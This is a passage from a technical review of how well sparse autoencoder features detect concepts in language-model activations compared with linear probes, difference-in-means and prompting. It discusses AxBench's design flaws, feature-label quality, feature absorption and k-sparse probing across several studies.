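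Bag of words scores only 0.028 below DiffMean, so a detector that responds only to vocabulary could do well on this benchmark, and a better one has little room to score higher. This doesn't show that DiffMean or the probe detects only vocabulary. Testing whether activations carry information that the words don't would require concepts that a writer can express in many ways without naming them.

A later experiment suggests that the task is coarse as well as lexical. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built dictionaries by clustering activations into regions. Each activation joins the nearest existing region if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. Rumbelow scored a text against a region by the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's token activations and the region's average activation, and used the 144 training texts to pick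 the best region for each concept, as SAE-A does with features. On the 500 concepts for layer 20 of the 2B model, a dictionary with 5,796 regions reached a mean AUROC of 0.937, and one with only 226 regions reached 0.889.

With 500 concepts and 226 regions, at least 275 concepts must share a region with another concept. Two concepts that share a region have the same detector, so its output can't distinguish them. The detector can still score well on both, because the negatives for each concept are mostly unrelated replies. AxBench doesn't test the Golden Gate Bridge detector on texts written for other landmarks, though a hard negative may happen to be similar to one.

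### Few hard negatives, and two authors

The hard negatives were meant to prevent easy successes of this kind, but there are few of them. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and between two and eight hard negatives per concept in AxBench's small ten-concept set for layer 31 of the 9B model. The set has 768 texts in total, so each concept has an average of 4.8 hard negatives, or about 12% of its negatives. A detector that ranked every positive above every ordinary negative but did no better than chance on the hard ones would have an AUROC of about 0.882 + ½ × 0.118 = 0.94, the same as the best averages in the table. If the full sets have a similar mix, a detector could get a top score without being able to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from a dental bridge.

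Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore also computed the AUROC against hard negatives alone. They compared three detectors:

- The SAE entry is the feature whose label defines the concept, with maximum pooling.
- The activation oracle is a copy of Gemma trained to answer questions about activations. It receives the average activation of the reply and a yes/no question about the concept, and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".
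- HARP is their own method, in which a GPT-4o mini agent writes 25 sentences as minimal pairs, alike except for the concept. HARP takes the difference in means and scores a text by its highest-scoring token.

| Detector | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The usual AUROC, computed on all negatives, is nearly the same for HARP and the oracle, but their scores differ by 0.10 on the hard negatives. The averages are noisy because there are only ten concepts, with a handful of hard negatives each, so the exact sizes of these differences are not very reliable. The comparison also omits the probe and DiffMean as Wu and colleagues trained them, so we don't know where HARP would rank in the larger table.

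The SAE feature's score barely fell on hard negatives. It should have dropped sharply if the feature's main problem were responding to the wrong sense of a word, so the problem is more likely that the feature doesn't respond to some positives. If a feature is zero on a text about the bridge, that text ties with every negative on which the feature is also zero, whatever the negative is about. Together with the F1 results, this suggests that some features detect their concept well and others hardly respond to it. Such a mixture would give a mediocre average on both kinds of negative and wouldn't gain much when positives become rare.

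The ordinary negatives have another flaw. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives, but Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, and the two models may well differ in phrasing and formatting. A classifier could separate many of the training texts by recognising which model wrote them. It could also use genre. The positives for a concept about debugging are all replies to coding instructions, while the negatives also include mathematics and general text, so detecting code would already work fairly well.

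The probe, DiffMean, bag of words, and SAE-A (in its choice of feature) can all benefit from these shortcuts because they learn from both classes of training text, whereas prompting and an SAE feature chosen by its label can't. Part of the gap between the probe and the plain SAE feature could therefore come from how the texts were made, but probably not most of it. HARP used none of AxBench's training texts, and one model wrote both halves of its minimal pairs, yet it beat the SAE feature by 0.19 on the same ten concepts. Prompting, which also learned nothing from the training texts, beat the SAE feature by 0.23 on average over the full benchmark.

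### Is the comparison fair to SAEs?

Taking the concepts from the SAE's own labels helps the SAE in one way, because it supposedly has a feature for every concept on the list. A list from someone with a practical need, such as a moderator looking for threats, would include concepts the SAE never learned. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this an "oracle" setting for the SAE, since the experimenter knows exactly which feature to use.

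That is true only if the label is right. GPT-4o mini writes the texts from the label and has no information about when the feature is active. Suppose a feature responds to the word "Gate" in the name of the bridge, but the automatic labeller has called it "references to San Francisco landmarks". Many of the positive texts will then be about Alcatraz or the cable cars, and the feature won't be active on them. It will score badly, even though it may be an excellent detector of something narrower. DiffMean and the probe don't have this problem, because they are trained on texts that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same label as the test texts.

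Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor performance partly reflects the limits of automatic labelling, and that better labels might improve it. They tried to correct for this with SAE-A, whose score of 0.917 shows that the dictionary usually contains some feature that separates the texts, even when the labelled one doesn't. They also see SAEs and supervised methods as complementary, since supervised methods need a good source of examples.

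At both sites in the 2B tests, AxBench applies SAEs trained on the base model's activations to the instruction-tuned model. Tuning changes the activations, so some features may no longer respond as their labels suggest. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the SAE's low rank, because the 9B SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned model itself and their labelled features do worse, scoring 0.631 and 0.659 against 0.735 and 0.755 in the 2B tests. The models, layers and concepts also differ, so the mismatch may still lower the 2B scores.

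A smaller doubt is whether AxBench pooled token scores by maximum or by mean, since the paper describes both. Later use of the benchmark suggests the maximum. Rumbelow took each text's maximum over tokens, following AxBench's own AUROC evaluator, and Balasubramanian and Feizi did the same for the SAE and for HARP. The pooling rule can make little difference for an SAE feature, so it probably can't explain the gap of about 0.25 between the SAE feature and the probe.

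The fairest test of the SAE on AxBench is SAE-A, which uses the same labelled texts as its competitors and scores 0.025 below DiffMean on average. Rumbelow's result makes it less convincing to attribute this gap to SAE-A having to choose from a dictionary built without labels, while DiffMean computes its direction from the labelled texts. Her clustering dictionary was also built without labels, and she chose among its regions by the same rule. It scored 0.937 at layer 20 of the 2B model, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A and 0.946 for DiffMean and the probe, even though it offered about a third as many candidates as the SAE's 16,384 features.

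Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because cosine similarities almost never tie, while SAE features often do. How Rumbelow represented a region also mattered. At the same setting, scoring by similarity to the activation that started the region gave only 0.832. She also took the other methods' scores from the published results rather than rerunning the methods. Even so, a dictionary built without labels can evidently come within 0.01 of the supervised directions on this benchmark, which the Gemma Scope SAE does not do.

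## Choosing which feature stands for a concept

In AxBench, the plain SAE entry and SAE-A use the same dictionary and differ only in which feature they use for a concept. The plain entry's feature is chosen by its written label and averages 0.695, while SAE-A's is chosen using labelled texts and averages 0.917. DiffMean averages 0.942, so choosing the feature with labelled texts removes about nine-tenths of the SAE's deficit.

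### By label or by examples

To choose a feature by its label, an experimenter searches for the feature whose label best fits the concept and uses that feature's activation as the score. This requires a label for every feature but no examples of the concept. AxBench skips the search because each of its concepts is already a feature's label.

SAE-A needs labelled texts but no written labels for the features. It searches the whole dictionary, which has 16,384 features at layer 20 of the 2B model, for the one with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts. A search this wide will also find features that score well by chance. If all 16,384 features gave independent random scores, the best would still reach an AUROC of nearly 0.7 on the training texts. On new texts, that feature would score about 0.5, so chance can't explain SAE-A's AUROC of 0.917 on the test texts.

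### How features get their labels

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the passages where the feature is most active, with the tokens that activate it marked. GPT-4o mini wrote Neuronpedia's default labels.

The marks draw attention to single words, which is probably one reason labels tend to describe token-level concepts. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt" but was labelled "belt". A model that writes texts from this label will produce sentences about clothing, which probably won't activate the feature.

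Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia described as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence about HTML, written from that description, didn't activate the feature, but a sentence about the programming language Dart activated it at 135.5, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for it (80.6).

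Both errors are easier to make when the labelling model receives only the strongest activations, because these don't show what the feature does at moderate strength or which similar texts leave it inactive. Puri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that passages from the whole range of activations produce descriptions that cover more of a feature's behaviour. Two more recent methods follow this idea. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bands by activation strength, adds a band of inactive ones and samples from every band. It then checks each label by having a language model predict, from the label alone, which band other documents belong to.

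What a feature appears to detect also depends on the corpus. A feature for sports results would look like a baseball feature if the corpus covered no other sport. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset they used to interpret it.

### Measured label quality

Puri and colleagues measured a score they call clarity for 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts based on each feature's label, and the team compared the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts. Apart from how it treats ties, clarity equals |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

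Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43 for the SAE with about 16,000 features, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. AxBench reports an AUROC of 0.755 for the same layer of the instruction-tuned model, so two teams using different texts got similar results. For an SAE with about 65,000 features, average clarity was only 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write. Their own labels, written with improved prompts, raised average clarity to 0.57 for the smaller SAE and 0.46 for the larger one.

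The same labels scored higher in a test on natural text, in which GPT-4o mini rated whether existing passages contained the labelled concept. The smaller SAE scored 0.67, on the same scale as clarity. The passages included the feature's strongest activations, which makes this test easier. Still, Puri and colleagues found a group of low-clarity features whose labels were roughly right about natural text but not precise enough for writing new texts that activate the feature. AxBench's positive texts are written from labels, which greatly lowers these features' scores.

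He and colleagues tested labels for 300 features at each of layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers AxBench uses for that model. In the stricter of two tests, a language model wrote ten sentences from a label, and a sentence passed if it raised the feature's activation above half of its highest recorded value. In the other test, a feature passed if its average activation was higher on five texts written to activate it than on five neutral ones.

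| Source of the labels | Sentences passing, layer 20 | Sentences passing, layer 31 | Features passing, layer 20 | Features passing, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21.0% | 27.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 49.4% | 71.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 49.3% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 54.5% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to detection. With the default labels, about a third of the features were no more active on texts about their labelled concept than on neutral texts. This fits the explanation that AxBench's average of 0.695 combines good detectors with features that hardly respond to their labelled concept. Using stronger models to write the labels reduced these failures considerably without any change to the SAE. SAEExplainer, the team's own method, also trains the labelling model on feedback from the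 activations. The model proposes several labels, and SAEExplainer generates texts from each and rewards the labels whose texts activate the feature.

No labelling method can help if a feature has no nameable meaning. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and wrong for 22, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The proportion may be quite different elsewhere, because the team judged one large SAE by hand from its top passages and found that good labels were more common among its low-numbered features.

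Important features can have poor labels too. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2 features to select training data, looked up the four features that mattered most to its method. One had no label. Another was labeled "numbers after quotes", but in the passages that activated it most, it was active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's".

### Features that miss part of their concept

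Even a perfectly labelled feature may not be active on every instance of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Of the new passages that did not activate the feature, human raters called 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

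Only about 6% of these well-described features had this problem. However, the team had to exclude most of the SAE's features because they activated too rarely or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own passages. The new passages also imitate the originals, so the test can miss parts of a concept that the originals don't include. Across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

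Splitting is one way for a feature to miss part of its concept. A small dictionary may have one feature for words beginning with L, while a larger one has separate features for capital L and lowercase l. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pair in a Gemma Scope SAE. Even if each feature detects its own half perfectly, neither has good recall for "starts with L". To measure splitting, they fit a classifier on the best k features for a letter and then on the best k + 1. They count a split if the extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold.

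Chanin and colleagues also defined feature absorption, in which a general feature has exceptions that are hard to predict. Suppose a "starts with L" feature is active on "lamp", "ladder" and "lemon" but not on "lion". The dictionary also has a lion feature whose decoder row includes both the direction for the letter L and the direction for lions. The SAE can therefore rebuild the activation for "lion" without the L feature.

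Training favours this arrangement because it makes the code sparser. Let a be the direction for "starts with L" and b the direction for "lion", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "lamp" is then a, ignoring everything else about lamps, and the activation for "lion" is a + b. With absorption, the L feature's encoder direction changes from a to a − b, and the lion feature's decoder row changes from b to a + b:

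| Word | L feature, no absorption | Lion feature, no absorption | L feature, absorption | Lion feature, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions rebuild both words perfectly, but for "lion" the feature values add up to 2 without absorption and 1 with it, so absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove that in this setting, the expected penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, at a rate equal to the specific concept's frequency. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with a more general one, the general concept's feature was inactive whenever both occurred. If the specific concept also occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general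 feature was still active when both occurred, but more weakly.

Their main example in a real model is a feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that detects words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but is inactive on "short". A feature for variants of "short" is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the first letter of "short". When they first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

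To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues collect words starting with a given letter that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature for that letter is inactive. They count a word as a case of absorption if one other feature affects the model's answer much more than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is weakly active. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe's F1 on first letters.

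We can calculate what lost recall does to a detector's score. If a feature has recall r and is never active on a negative, it wins r of the pairs and ties the rest, so

AUROC = r + ½(1 − r) = (1 + r)/2

A feature scores 0.75 if it covers one half of an evenly split concept, and 0.90 if it loses a fifth of its concept to absorption. Splitting and absorption usually lower the score less for whole texts than for single words, because a text may mention the concept several times and one activation is enough to detect it.

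Splitting and absorption probably explain only a small part of the SAE's low AxBench score. By the same formula, a feature with no false positives needs a recall of 0.83 to reach SAE-A's score of 0.917, so a single feature usually covers most of the concept if the experimenter finds the right one. First letters are also an unusually hard case, because each is a general concept shared by every word that begins with it. Absorption is a greater concern for a safety monitor, because the few cases it misses may be the most important ones.

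*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) disputes the idea that features simply split as dictionaries grow. The paper studies SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large embedding models (which turn whole texts into vectors). Many features of the small SAEs recur in all the larger ones, and large enough SAEs contain both general and specific features. A large dictionary can therefore still have a feature for a general concept, but absorption may stop that feature from activating on some examples of the concept. In the example above, the dictionary has a general L feature with exactly the right decoder row, but that feature is inactive on "lion".

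### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replace automatic labels with ones people have already supplied. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The pipeline looks for features whose activity matches a tag:

1. Run Gemma 2 9B on each post and its comments, and compute the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
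2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. Try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Score each pair of feature and tag by its calibrated F1 at the best threshold.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, drop features that seem to have little influence on the model's output, and keep the 50 best pairs.

Ordinary F1 depends on the base rate, so scores for common and rare tags aren't comparable. The calibrated version reweights the false positives as if every tag had the same base rate π₀. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the tag's actual base rate, then

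calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 200 of 20,000 posts, w is about 10, so each false positive counts tenfold. This can change which threshold is best:

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 20 | 120 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Higher | 50 | 2 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

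High thresholds are preferred because users often leave out tags for side topics. A post that mentions Europe in passing may have no "Europe" tag, and a high threshold picks out posts that are mainly about the topic. However, a high threshold also excludes some good detectors. If a feature is active only on the word "baseball", and the word appears once in a 100-token post, the feature has a share of 1% and fails even the lowest threshold, although maximum pooling would detect it easily.

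Jørgensen and Hansen tested the resulting labels by steering, not by detection. They fixed a feature at a high value while the model wrote, and a language model rated whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and included the tagged topic. On several of the 11 forums, the features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did much worse, about as badly as the SAE features in AxBench. The results held at a layer the team hadn't used to tune the pipeline, but the method didn't work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

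Better labels are only part of the reason for the improvement. The pipeline's features also beat random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline seems to select features that are easier to steer with. It also keeps only the best matches, while AxBench samples its concepts from a published list.

Testing a feature by steering shows its causal effect, which can't be an accident of the dataset used for labelling. But a feature that steers well doesn't necessarily detect well. In AxBench, SAE-A's choice of features raised the detection score by 0.222, yet its steering score was slightly lower than the plain SAE's (0.157 against 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 2). Steering and detection performance can differ because steering uses a feature's decoder row, while detection uses its encoder column. For example, the L feature in the absorption example could steer a model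 towards words beginning with L but fail to detect "lion".

### When labelled examples choose the feature

Users of an SAE don't need labelled examples if they choose a feature by its label. Prompting also needs only a description of the concept, so it is the natural method to compare with, and it scored far higher on AxBench. Choosing a feature by AUROC or calibrated F1 requires labelled texts, which could also be used to fit a probe or compute a difference in means. Wu and colleagues compared SAE-A with both of these methods using the same labelled texts, and SAE-A scored slightly lower than each. Jørgensen and Hansen did not fit a probe to their tagged posts, so their results don't show whether an SAE feature is the best use of those tags.

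The SAE might still have an advantage when labelled texts are very scarce, because picking one feature from a fixed list leaves less room for overfitting than setting the 2,304 weights of a probe on Gemma 2 2B. But a long list can contain useless features that separate the texts by chance. With five positive and five negative texts, a random score without ties has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the positives first, so about 65 of 16,384 useless features would look perfect. Sparse features often give several texts the same score, which makes such accidents rarer. AxBench doesn't test which of these effects is stronger, because it gives every concept 144 training texts.

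## Classifiers built on SAE features against classifiers on raw activations

When one feature misses part of a concept, several features together may cover it. A classifier could add the feature for capital L to the one for lowercase l, or subtract a dentistry feature from a bridge feature to exclude dental bridges. Like SAE-A, such a classifier needs labelled texts, so the natural comparison is with a linear probe on the raw activations.

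### k-sparse probing

The usual way to build a classifier from several features is k-sparse probing, which lets it use only k of them:

1. Run the model and the SAE on the training texts, and keep one value per feature for each text, such as its value at the last token.
2. For each feature, take its average value over the positive texts and its average over the negative texts, and compute the absolute difference.
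3. Keep the k features with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values.
5. Compute the AUROC on texts held out from training.

The method comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons in the feed-forward layers of seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers probed for more than 100 concepts and varied k to see how many neurons each concept needed. With k = 1, they found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to properties such as "is Python code". In early layers, a concept usually needed several neurons, each of which also responded to many other things. They scored the probes by F1 and used precision and recall as clues to what a neuron represents. For example, a neuron that detects French with high precision but low recall may respond only to French nouns.

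Ranking features one at a time avoids having to compare whole sets of them. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 10⁵⁴ different sets of 16, far too many to try. But this ranking ignores overlap, so it may keep two features that are active on the same texts. It also depends on the scale of each feature, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Suppose one feature is active at strength 50 on 12% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, and another is active at strength 1 on 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. The differences in means are 6 − 5 = 1 and 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the first feature ranks higher, even though its AUROC is 0.51 and the second's is 0.925. A larger k makes this less of a problem, because both features are then selected and the regression can give more weight to the better one.

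### 113 datasets and a practitioner's toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., February 2025) uses k-sparse probing to compare SAE features with raw activations on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks include telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a tweet is happy, and whether one sentence follows from another. The SAE may not have a feature that matches a given task, because the tasks, unlike AxBench's concepts, were not taken from the SAE's own labels.

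The main experiments use the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes draw on Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, with k set to 16 or 128. Five methods work on the raw activations:

- logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights
- logistic regression on the activations' top principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training texts
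- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method gets ten settings to choose from, and the datasets have 1,945 test texts on average.

With this many methods, some SAE probe will win on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ask whether a practitioner who already has the five baselines would gain anything by adding SAE probes. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only that method's test AUROC counts. The benefit of SAE probes is the test AUROC with them in the toolkit minus the test AUROC without them. The scores on one dataset might be:

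| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw activations | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost, raw activations | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets a test score of 0.90. With them, the practitioner picks the SAE probe with k = 128 and gets 0.89, so the SAE's benefit is −0.01. An experimenter who looked only at test scores would have reported that the SAE probe with k = 16 outperformed logistic regression.

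The rule relies on validation data that resemble the test data. Under label noise or distribution shift the two differ, so in those conditions the team compared logistic regression on raw activations directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average test AUROC slightly lower with them in the toolkit |
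| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Share of positives, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped, from 0 to 50% | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts, 300 texts each | Often worse than logistic regression |

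The team repeated only the first four conditions on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results were similar. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

The set-up has small biases both for and against the SAE probes. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may favour the baselines. They also chose which SAEs to use partly from test scores, which favours the SAE probes. Putting several SAE probes in the toolkit gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that scored well on validation data by luck, but the baselines also did better in direct comparisons that didn't use the toolkit rule.

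Many of the datasets are also easy. Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores for 46 of them, and logistic regression on raw activations reaches at least 0.99 on 21 of these. No method could improve much on that, so the ordinary setting understates any difference between good methods, and the harder conditions matter more.

In the shift experiments, the team found why one SAE probe failed to detect the phrase "living room" in French texts. One feature scored 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French. Its label described mentions of living rooms in general, but the feature detected an English phrase.

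The team also tried to repair three of the failing probes by having a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and didn't help on the third. In the living-room task, the feature that scored best on French text was labelled as laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last.

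### Probes that use every token

All of these probes use only the last token, which may seem to put features that are active only on the relevant word at a disadvantage. An earlier experiment on a single dataset about bioweapons found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over the text. Its baseline was poor, because it used the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, and single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning.

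Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better one, an attention probe. It learns two directions, q to decide which tokens matter and v to score them:

score = Σₜ aₜ · (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

The weights aₜ add up to 1. If q points towards tokens about sport, a token such as "homer" gets most of the weight, and the text's score is close to that token's score. If q is zero, all the weights are equal, and the text's score is the mean of the token scores.

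They describe the sample as 60 datasets but list results for the 46 mentioned above. Averaging those results gives:

| Probe | Tokens used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | last | 0.934 |
| SAE probe | last | 0.919 |
| SAE probe, maximum of each feature | all | 0.924 |
| Attention probe on raw activations | all | 0.940 |

The SAE rows are for a dictionary with an average of 408 active features per token. By the team's count, the SAE probe beats the raw probe on one of 46 datasets (2.2%) when both use the last token. With maximum pooling, the SAE probe wins on nine datasets (19.6%), but this falls to four (8.7%) when the baselines include the attention probe.

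Pooling helps with some tasks and hurts with others. On hate speech detection, the SAE probe with maximum pooling scores higher than the raw last-token probe (0.788 against 0.722) but lower than the attention probe (0.812). On paraphrase detection, maximum pooling lowers the SAE probe's score from 0.823 to 0.777, and the raw last-token probe scores 0.891. A hateful word can appear anywhere in a text, whereas paraphrase detection depends on the whole text, which favours the last token.

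Tillman and Mossing (2025), two OpenAI researchers, reported results more favourable to SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on a version of GPT-4o, took each feature's maximum over the text, and fitted a logistic regression to the 1,000 features with the largest differences in means. These SAE probes were generally better than last-token probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. On the sentiment of film reviews, the SAE probes did worse when there was little training data. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to taking the maximum over the text, since most of the information about sentiment seems to be at the last token.

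Tillman and Mossing confirmed that maximum pooling improves classifiers on SAE features and worsens classifiers on raw activations, but they didn't test an attention probe. Their result is therefore more comparable to the 19.6% figure than to the 8.7% figure. It is good evidence for using all the tokens, but weaker evidence for using an SAE to do so. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in their models, features, classifiers and baselines.

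### Why raw activations are hard to beat

Raw activations contain all the information in SAE features, which is a general reason to expect these results. An SAE computes its feature values z from the activation x alone, so any classifier on z is also a classifier on x that runs x through the SAE first. The reverse is not true, because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and whatever it drops is missing from z. With unlimited data and a free choice of classifier, raw activations therefore can't do worse than SAE features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which argues for a different use of SAEs, attribute SAEs' poor concept detection to this loss of information.

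The argument is weaker for linear classifiers, because the function σ between x and z is nonlinear. Suppose activations have one dimension, and a concept is present at −2 and 2 but absent at 0. A linear probe on x ranks one positive above the negative and the other below it, for an AUROC of 0.5. An SAE with the features ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) gives (0, 1) for −2, (1, 0) for 2 and (0, 0) for 0. Adding the two features separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe on SAE features could therefore beat one on raw activations when a concept is present at both ends of a direction and absent in the middle.

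This rarely seems to matter on the 113 datasets. Three of the five baselines (decision trees, nearest neighbours and the neural network) can also handle such shapes, but logistic regression had the highest test AUROC of the five more often than any other baseline.

Several results suggest that SAE probes do worse mainly because SAEs lose information from the activations. SAEs with more active features per token keep more of that information, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on them perform better, while dictionary size hardly matters. Across the 46 datasets, the average last-token AUROC rises from 0.908 with 68 active features to 0.919 with 408, compared with 0.934 for probes on raw activations. Increasing the number of active features improved the probes on almost every dataset.

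Tillman and Mossing checked this more directly. In their SAE, σ sets all but 64 features per token to zero, so they also trained probes on the values before that step. A linear probe on those values is equivalent to a linear probe on x, so it should recover the information σ removes. On film reviews, it did about as well as a probe on the raw activations.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of artificial activations built from known features, so the correct label for every activation is certain and there is no doubt about whether human labels match the model's own concepts. Logistic regression probes on the activations identified the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes were trained on well over a million activations, so this experiment measures what the SAE loses when data are plentiful. The results don't show whether the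 SAE would help someone with ten examples.

In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new kind of SAE clearly beat older ones on SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares classifiers on eight of SAEBench's text datasets. SAE features at best matched raw activations, with both at 92.21%. A slower method, which has no encoder and instead searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary entries for each activation separately, did only slightly better, at 92.38%. It also beat a TopK SAE by 1.2 percentage points on average, which suggests that part of the SAE's shortfall comes from its quick, one-step encoder.

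### Does the SAE help when labels are scarce?

If the SAE can't add information, it could still help by giving the probe a useful bias. An SAE probe with k = 16 fits only 16 weights, so it is less likely to overfit. If real concepts tend to correspond to a few features, this restriction rules out mostly wrong answers, and the SAE probe should compare best with a raw-activation probe when training data are scarcest.

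The 113 datasets don't support this. Adding SAE probes to the baseline methods gave no average gain at any of the 20 training set sizes, including the smallest. With only a handful of texts, most methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE. At the smallest sizes, the SAE probe therefore replaced the baseline on many datasets without needing a higher validation score. If its bias were strongly helpful, these replacements should have raised the average.

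The bias may fail because, with so few texts and so many features, some useless features separate the classes by chance. Raw probes also have a bias, since a strong penalty on large weights keeps them close to the difference-in-means direction, which can be computed without a search.

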